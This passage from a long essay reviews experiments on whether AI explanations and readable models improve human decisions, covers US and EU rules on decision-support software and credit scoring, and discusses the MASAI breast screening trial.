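Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, so most of the gain probably didn't come from understanding the AI. People alone were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so almost anything that made people follow the AI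 more would have helped.

In the other experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues calculated that nearly all of these explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, so anyone who had done the calculation first could have predicted the result.

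### A direct test of readable models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a readable model helps the person who uses it. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about each apartment (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Everyone saw all eight facts, and the two versions of the model nearly always predicted the same price. Any difference in people's decisions therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, not from its accuracy.

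In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. They were also slightly more confident in the model than people with the eight-input black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's, and no more accurate. People with any version of the model did better than people without one, but they showed under-reliance, which means ignoring a model's advice when it is right, and would have done better still by copying its predictions.

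The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it added \$350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, so here transparency increased over-reliance, which means following advice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran the later experiments partly to find out why.

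| Experiment | People | What was new | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting the large mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole United States | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

They suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, people who understood the formula had also just written down its inflated price as their guess of the model's prediction, which may have raised their own estimates. The harm remained in the fourth experiment, which left out that guess, so distraction probably explains at least part of it. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-input formula also made the largest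 errors of any group with a model, which is another sign of overload.

This is bad news for the hospital's points score. Its advantage in the previous section came from the assumption that doctors would trust it more because they could read it. The third experiment measured something close to trust, called the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

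Someone who first guesses \$800,000, sees a prediction of \$1,000,000 and settles on \$900,000 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the readable two-input model and the eight-input black box. If doctors behave the same way, they will trust the hospital's two models about equally and make better decisions with the black box.

Being able to read the model helped the researchers themselves, who chose the apartment with three bathrooms because the formula showed that the model would overvalue it. The workers saw the same formula but didn't notice the problem. This fits the pneumonia case, where readable models helped researchers who were looking for errors and had time to find them. It is much weaker support for showing the formula to a doctor during a shift.

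The experiments covered one task and one type of model, and the workers were members of the public who received a flat fee however well they did. They may have distrusted the two-input model because they could see six facts that it ignored. Doctors can check a points score against their medical knowledge, whereas most people have never priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, twenty physicians predicted whether a treatment would control patients' lung cancer, first alone and then with a simple model, a logistic regression accompanied by SHAP explanations. Across 200 assessments, their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, and the share of positive cases they identified rose from 72% to 87%. But they never saw the model's predictions without the explanations, so the improvement could have come entirely from the predictions.

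### Explanations and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all the earlier experiments where explanations seemed to help, the AI alone was more accurate than people were with its help. The explanations may therefore have worked only by making people defer to the AI more often. An explanation should also help people see when the AI is wrong.

The study therefore used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, and others answered 20 logic questions from an American law school admission test. Participants with AI help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words chosen by LIME or a human expert. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

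On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw highlighted words, they were right 88% of the time. In the other tasks too, help from the AI raised accuracy, but explanations added no significant improvement. Explanations written by people did no better, so the result can't be due only to faults in LIME.

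The explanations did change people's decisions. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. One would expect this if explanations mainly make advice more persuasive. On the book reviews, however, the same type of explanation raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were so obvious that people had learned to be careful.

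Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent over-reliance by giving people the case for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting the AI wasn't enough, because they still had to find the right answer themselves. So does a doctor who learns from an explanation that a warning is suspect.

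### Experiments with doctors

Doctors know much more about their task than online workers do, so they should be better able to use an explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* describes an experiment with 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on patients with and without melanoma, was 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, a statistically significant difference. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

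That gain of 2.8 points is nearly as large as the gap between the hospital's two models, and these doctors got it without giving up a more accurate model. The gain may not be reliable, though. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which expert dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer, and found that explanations gave no improvement over plain advice.

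*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with a similarly modest result, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The last increase wasn't statistically significant. The surgeons also saw the map last, so a third look at the scan could account for some of that increase. The review rated only eight of its roughly 50 studies as having a low risk of bias.

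Doctors can find an explanation helpful even when it does little to improve their decisions. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces with support from an AI. They found the support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had a limited effect on their diagnoses. Doctors learn more from an explanation that reveals a mistake than from one that agrees with them.

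Some positive results come from tests in which explanations were almost certain to help. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its authors acknowledge that participants saw only correct advice, so persuading them to follow the AI could only help. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that part or all of the benefit could disappear once some of the advice is wrong.

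### What the experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so they produced 370 effect sizes. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe the paper as a meta-analysis of 370 studies.

Vaccaro and colleagues express each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 points, for example, a $g$ of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The update covers only generative AI, such as chat assistants, and draws on 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, though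 only 171 of these include how the AI performed alone.

| People with AI compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but the combination usually does worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI ($g = +0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$).

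In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

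In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. An average over so many different tasks can hide explanations that work, but the result is still evidence against expecting explanations to improve decisions in general. The analysis also grouped every kind of explanation together, so its result is not specific to interpretable models.

The 2026 update was more favourable, finding larger improvements over people alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation ($p = 0.002$). Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. AI agents also did most of the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with understanding a model. A chat assistant's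 explanation can contain facts and arguments that help with the task, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer.

### Whether the experiments were fair to explanations

Most of the larger experiments used online workers with no expertise and little to lose. These experiments may understate the benefit of explanations, which should help most when the reader knows enough to check them. The type of participant made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 update online workers gained less from AI than other people did. The experiments with doctors suggest that experts may gain a few points from explanations, or nothing.

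Low motivation can't explain all of the disappointing results either. Bansal and colleagues paid people for each correct answer and added a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews. Nobody could earn that bonus by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time. None of the doctors in the experiments described here was deciding a real patient's treatment. Real responsibility might make them read an explanation more carefully, but a busy ward would leave them less time to do so.

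A more interesting objection is that people in most of the studies had no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (August 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people were told the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people cannot learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong advice.

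When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.31$). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive ($g = +0.30$), but it was based on only 24 effect sizes from ten papers, and the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. None of the experiments randomly assigned who received feedback, so something else about those papers could explain the difference.

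These figures also compare explanations with feedback to explanations without it, so they don't show that people with feedback need explanations. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, participants got feedback after every answer and beat the AI, but they did just as well when they saw only its confidence as when they also saw explanations.

Good feedback may be hard to get in a hospital. If doctors treat a patient after the model gives a warning and the patient recovers, nobody knows whether the warning was false or the treatment worked. Practice on old cases would avoid some of this problem, as long as the hospital chose cases in which treatment hadn't hidden the answer.

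### Showing uncertainty

To help a doctor decide when to trust a warning, a hospital could simply show how likely the warning is to be right. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 272 online participants, who judged whether each of 40 people earned more than \$80,000 a year. The AI, a random forest, was right for 80% of those people.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy |
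|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Its prediction | 79.0% |
| Its prediction, and the fact that it was right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Its prediction and its confidence in each case | 82.5% |
| Its prediction and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. They also did better than the AI, while people who saw only its prediction did slightly worse than the AI. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy was of little use, probably because that figure is the same for every case and so can't show which advice to reject.

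Behzad and colleagues calculated the accuracy on similar cases by training a decision tree to predict the random forest's mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and the screen showed how often the forest had been right for each group. A hospital could likewise use a simple model to find where its black box does badly, perhaps for dialysis patients, while still using the black box to make predictions.

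Showing a model's confidence can also mislead people. Behzad and colleagues chose cases so that the AI was overconfident in half of its mistakes. People who saw its confidence were more likely to follow those mistakes than people who saw only its prediction, but less likely to follow mistakes for which its confidence was suitably low. A hospital should therefore check that the model is well calibrated before displaying its confidence. The 2024 meta-analysis found no reliable benefit from showing confidence, so this experiment may be more favourable than most. Still, the hospital could try showing confidence while keeping the black box.

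### Asking for the person's judgement first

Seeing the formula did no harm in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, perhaps because participants made their own judgment before seeing the model. A doctor who does the same has already assessed the patient without the model's influence. The comparison with the earlier experiments is imperfect, because the third also changed other things, such as the number of practice cases. People who judged first still didn't make better use of the readable model than of the black box.

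A drawback of judging first is that people tend to stick to their initial answer. Across ten data sets, Berger and colleagues found in *Beyond AI advice* that people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time. When their own answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept it 80% of the time. They resisted good advice nearly as much as bad advice, and because the AI was right in most disagreements, under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance.

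### Combining independent judgements

Berger and colleagues propose the hybrid confirmation tree, a method in which people never see the AI's advice. One person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. The method doesn't require anyone to understand the AI, because nobody has to work out when to trust it.

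They tested the method on more than 41,000 past judgements by 1,229 people, including diagnoses of skin cancer and bowel lesions and predictions of rearrest. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had worked without the AI and calculated what the method would have decided. In all ten data sets, the method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 points overall.

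The gain comes from the way the method settles disagreements:

| | Share of all cases | People with advice were right | Second person was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

In 100 cases, the second person would gain about 8 correct answers in the first row and lose about 4 in the second. The method is therefore worse than advice at catching the AI's mistakes, but it produces more correct answers overall because the AI was usually right. Advice could be the better option if the model made more mistakes, or if its mistakes were much more harmful than people's.

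The method also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two, and worse in three. All three were in the experiment on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance, so a second person helped little. In the experiment with expert dermatologists, the method raised accuracy by 3 points over advice, while explanations didn't raise it.

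For the hospital, suppose that a doctor is right with probability $p$ and the model with probability $a$, and that everyone's mistakes are independent. The method is then right with probability

$$pa + p^2(1-a) + pa(1-p)$$

The terms cover the cases where the first doctor and the model are both right, where the second doctor corrects the first, and where the second doctor corrects the model. With $p = 0.760$, this gives 88.4% for the black box and 87.2% for the points score. Both are higher than the 84.0% that the doctors achieved when they used the points score as advice. The black box remains more accurate than the points score because nobody reads either model when making the decision.

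Assuming independence is optimistic, because two doctors who trained together and look at the same signs will often make the same mistakes. If the second doctor always sided with the first, accuracy would fall to 76.0%, the same as with no model. The results on real data don't rely on this assumption, since they include whatever mistakes people shared. But Berger and colleagues calculated them from old decisions and didn't watch anyone use the method.

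The second person also takes time and costs money. The method needed one in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set, and with the black box the hospital would need one for about 32% of its patients. Part of the method's advantage may come simply from getting a second opinion, which a hospital could also add to ordinary advice. The method would suit reading scans, where a second radiologist can look at the image an hour later. It would be much harder to use on a ward at night, when one doctor has to decide quickly whether a patient is about to deteriorate.

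## What the law asks of decision support

Lawmakers had to write rules for decision support before experiments could show whether explanations improve decisions. The main rules in the United States and the European Union require somebody to provide reasons or information, but none requires an interpretable model. What they require often depends on whether the software advises a person or effectively decides. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments for explainable medical AI treat opaque advisory software as if it made the decisions itself. The law separates the two, but statutes draw the line in different places.

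### Medical software in the United States

American law normally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
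2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The agency sets out its current reading of these criteria in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and binds nobody. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers tell the professional:

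- what the software is for, and for which patients
- which inputs it uses and why they are relevant
- how the developers built and tested it, on what data and with what results
- the relevant facts about this patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs

The same recommendations apply to complex and proprietary software, so a black box could in principle qualify. The agency gives the example of a program that uses a patient's records, including her latest mammogram report, to list follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but they don't adequately disclose its inputs, the make-up of the training and test data, or the key variables behind each recommendation. A doctor can't review the basis for its advice, so the program is a device.

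The developers could probably fix all three faults without making the model interpretable. They could publish the inputs and the details of the data, and use a post-hoc method such as SHAP to list the key variables for each patient. The guidance doesn't specify how closely such a list must match the model's actual calculation, and Rudin's worry about all post-hoc explanations is that they may not match it.

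### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter about the third criterion. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, the agency considered the level of automation and the urgency of the decision because both make software more likely to replace a professional's judgement. Software failed the criterion if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, or if it supported an urgent decision. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute.

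The FDA issued a revision on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). It reissued the document with a minor correction on 29 January. The agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. It also moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, which is a more sensible place for it because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the reasons for advice.

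The agency's examples show where the boundary now falls:

| What the software does | Treatment under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure from practice guidelines, and shows how the patient's data match them | Not a device |
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
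| Warns of deterioration, using hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings | Device |
| Highlights abnormalities in a scan | Device |

Either of the hospital's two models would therefore count as a device if a vendor sold it as software that warns of imminent deterioration. Being readable wouldn't exempt the points score, because the FDA assumes that nobody has time to review the reasons for such a warning. It wouldn't exempt the mammography network that compares lumps with old cases either, because that network analyses images.

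The FDA reviews software that counts as a device, and it regularly authorises black boxes. In January 2025 the agency said it had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices. If the advice is not urgent and uses no images or signals, developers can either give doctors enough information to check it or give the FDA evidence about the product. London would presumably favour the second option, but FDA review can require much less than the trials he wants. On the most common route, 510(k), a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

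The exemption also depends on what the developer intends. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that professionals can review the basis for the advice. The agency doesn't require evidence that professionals actually review it in everyday practice.

### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

European data protection law is strictest about fully automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A company could try to avoid these rules by producing only a score and leaving the decision to someone else.

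A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method in general terms, but it kept the weights secret and maintained that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would owe no explanation if it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

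Under this test, a score's influence on the decision matters more than who formally signs it. If a hospital's doctors overrode a black-box model for only 10 patients in 1,000, the hospital would struggle to call the model merely advisory. But the Court was considering a credit agency, and it set no threshold for how much influence is too much.

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator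 or court, which then balances the interests of both sides.

This falls well short of requiring an interpretable model. A lender could publish every curve of an additive model and still fail the test if the customer couldn't understand them, while a suitable counterfactual explanation of a black box might pass. Counterfactuals don't reveal data errors, such as the repaid debt in the kind of contested loan decision Huang and Grote discuss, but the GDPR partly makes up for this by giving people a separate right to see their own data.

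### The EU's AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover decisions that a person actually makes with a model's advice. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many of them if the system counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, and Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices.

A high-risk system stays high-risk even when a person makes the final decision, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The law firm Freshfields reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines are explicit about this. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, explains that developers can claim an exemption for systems that do only narrow or preparatory work. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, such as credit-scoring systems.

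*Article 13* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer has to state the system's accuracy and known risks, but has to describe features that help explain its output only "where applicable". Under *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), organisations should also be able to understand how the system works. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own, so a developer could probably comply with a well-documented black box.

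Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system. The European Commission's *Article 14* describes this bias as a particular concern for systems that advise human decision-makers. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what may help.

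Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by some decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, including those of a loan officer who considers a score and then makes up her own mind. She could explain what she relied on without understanding how the score was calculated. The right applies only to uses listed in Annex III, so it would not usually help a patient whose doctor had used diagnostic software.

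Much of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It didn't postpone Article 86, which therefore still applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date given in *Article 113*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the original provision.

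Article 86 may achieve little in the meantime. The EU also postponed the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to any system until December 2027. A refused borrower is probably better off relying on the GDPR for now. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that Article 86 might have limited practical effect even without the postponement, because the GDPR already provides a similar right.

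### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the creditor to give the principal reasons, and telling an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

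The official commentary on Regulation B suggests a way to find the reasons when a lender uses a points score. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. For a hypothetical applicant, the comparison might look like this:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 28 | 30 | 2 |
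| Existing debt | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 14 | 20 | 6 |

The main reason for refusal is her existing debt, followed by her short credit history. The same calculation works for any model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. A black box that combines its inputs has no separate points to compare, so the lender has to estimate each input's contribution with a method such as SHAP. The estimates can depend on the method and on which other applicants the lender compares her with.

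The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, said in a May 2022 circular that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. The bureau added that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. In a second circular, in September 2023, it warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on its sample form if that wasn't the real one.

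The bureau has turned against much of its earlier guidance and withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so it is uncertain how much weight these circulars still carry in December 2026. That uncertainty doesn't help lenders much, because the circulars only interpreted a duty that the act and Regulation B impose.

This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring an interpretable model. A lender can still use a black box if it can accurately establish the main reasons for each refusal. But additive models usually lose little accuracy on tables of loan data and make the reasons much easier to prove. Many lenders would therefore need a large benefit from a black box to justify the legal risk.

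### Whether human review is only a formality

Many legal safeguards rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them. The experiments on over-reliance give this argument a good deal of support. Green also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and lets them avoid responsibility when things go wrong.

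In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that by concentrating on what developers must do, the act neglects how design and working conditions cause automation bias. Article 14 seems open to this criticism. A doctor with ten minutes per patient, for example, may understand automation bias but have no time to do anything about it.

The best reply to Green begins by distinguishing the review of complaints from the task of spotting bad advice as it arrives. His evidence is strongest against asking people to do the latter, case after case, usually with little information that the model lacks. Reviewing a complaint is easier because the applicant can supply a missing fact. A loan officer who receives proof that a debt was repaid, for example, doesn't have to detect the model's error unaided. This kind of review can work even when the model is a black box. In *Regulating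 for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) likewise argues that people can accept a system's authority without being able to dissect every output, if they get plain reasons for important decisions and a real chance to have those decisions reviewed.

That reply works much better for borrowers than for patients. A deteriorating patient can't file an appeal, and a later review won't undo the harm. The doctor has to spot bad advice as it arrives, so the hospital needs evidence that she can. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides. The hospital could use these records to check whether its doctors meet Campagner and colleagues' condition of being right more than half the time when they overrule the model, at least for patients whose treatment hasn't obscured whether the doctor or the model was right.

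Green's own proposal is similar but more demanding. He would require government agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and then get public approval, before adopting an algorithm. Anyone who makes this reply therefore concedes most of his criticism. If a hospital has no evidence that its doctors catch the black box's mistakes, it shouldn't accept weaker testing of the model on the grounds that a doctor makes the final decision.

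## When interpretability should give way

The law usually leaves hospitals free to use a black box, so they need their own grounds for deciding when to do so. The arguments and experiments so far suggest five conditions. A hospital has good reason to choose a black box over an interpretable model if:

1. its developers have seriously tried to build an interpretable model, and the best one is still less accurate by more than a tolerance they chose beforehand
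2. the black box improves decisions or outcomes in the place where people will use it, and not only test scores
3. validation, monitoring or later checks can find its errors
4. its users know little that the model doesn't, so an explanation would have little to help them combine
5. nobody affected has a claim to reasons that only an interpretable model could supply

People on one side or the other would dispute each of these conditions, and a black-box model that fails to meet one may still be a better choice than the interpretable model.

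### What each condition is for

If an interpretable model is about as accurate as a black box, the hospital should use it, because the black box would be harder to understand without being meaningfully more accurate. London puts the burden of proof on people who would give up accuracy, and Rudin puts it on people who want a black box. Requiring people who want a black box to first make a serious attempt at an interpretable model follows Rudin, but accepting the black box if that attempt fails follows London. Rudin might object that more work on the data could still close the gap in accuracy, so the hospital has to decide in advance how much work is enough. It might require trying three or four modern interpretable methods, tuned as carefully as the black box, and one round of correcting the data after reading the results.

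Accuracy on new cases is not enough without evidence of better decisions, contrary to what Holm called the Validation View. In a Danish trial, a model detected cardiac arrests in emergency calls, but its alerts didn't significantly increase the number that dispatchers identified. Hildt suggests that the lack of explanations may have made dispatchers hesitate. The model's many false alerts may have done so too, but nobody has studied the reasons. When advice fails in this way, the hospital can change the training, the display or the procedure and test again. Until a change works, the hospital should keep doing what it did before.

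Caruana would dispute that checks can replace reading the model, because he thinks no model is safe until an expert can understand and edit it. He is right about cases where treatment hides the outcome patients would have had without it, as it did for asthmatics with pneumonia. If the hospital can't find errors by checking, it needs better data or at least a readable model of the same records. If it can get neither, it probably shouldn't use any model for that decision.

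There are two objections to the condition about users' knowledge. Hatherley and colleagues would say that doctors nearly always have knowledge to add. The apartment-price experiments suggest that even people with knowledge to add may use an interpretable model no better than an opaque one. So if the users know a lot, the hospital should train them on both models and compare the decisions they make with each, rather than simply pick the interpretable one.

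Rueda and colleagues would say that anyone refused a scarce treatment has a claim to an explanation, while Babic and colleagues think a reliable system with a justifiable policy can be enough. When people have such a claim, a black box shouldn't make the decision, but its estimate may still be used in a rule that they can read and challenge.

### Breast screening

The best evidence for using a black box comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with Transpara, a commercial neural-network system. Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance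 across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had 29% more cancers detected per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The last row comes from the trial's final results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported them in January 2026. The row counts interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next, or within two years of a woman's last one. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed, so counting them tests whether fewer readings did any harm.

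The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI group's interval cancer rate could be at most 20% higher than the comparison group's. It was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI narrowly met this limit. The results don't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of that size could be due to chance.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with AI and 93 without). If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen much further, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms that soon, if ever. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, since most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation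 or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

Cancer screening meets most of the conditions. The radiologist looks at the same image as the AI, so she has little information that the AI lacks, and she can check any area it marks. Further tests catch false alarms, and missed cancers eventually appear in cancer registers. A woman who is called back may want to know why, but the radiologist can show her the suspicious area without explaining the network.

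The case for the black box is weakest on the requirement of a serious attempt at an interpretable model. The MASAI trial compared AI with current practice but didn't test an interpretable network. The mammography network that compares lumps with old cases isn't yet an alternative for screening, because a radiologist has to find the lump first. A screening programme needn't wait for an interpretable network, since the black box has already done at least as well as the existing method, but the programme should be willing to switch if an interpretable network matches these results in a trial.

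Wrong answers can also mislead radiologists. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In a smaller study, ten British readers found 71% of a particular set of cancers when they worked alone, but only 39% when they used an AI that had failed to flag those cancers. Both studies included far more AI errors than a real programme would encounter. MASAI's results already include the effect of any such mistakes by its radiologists, which is a good reason to trust a trial over a list of possible harms.

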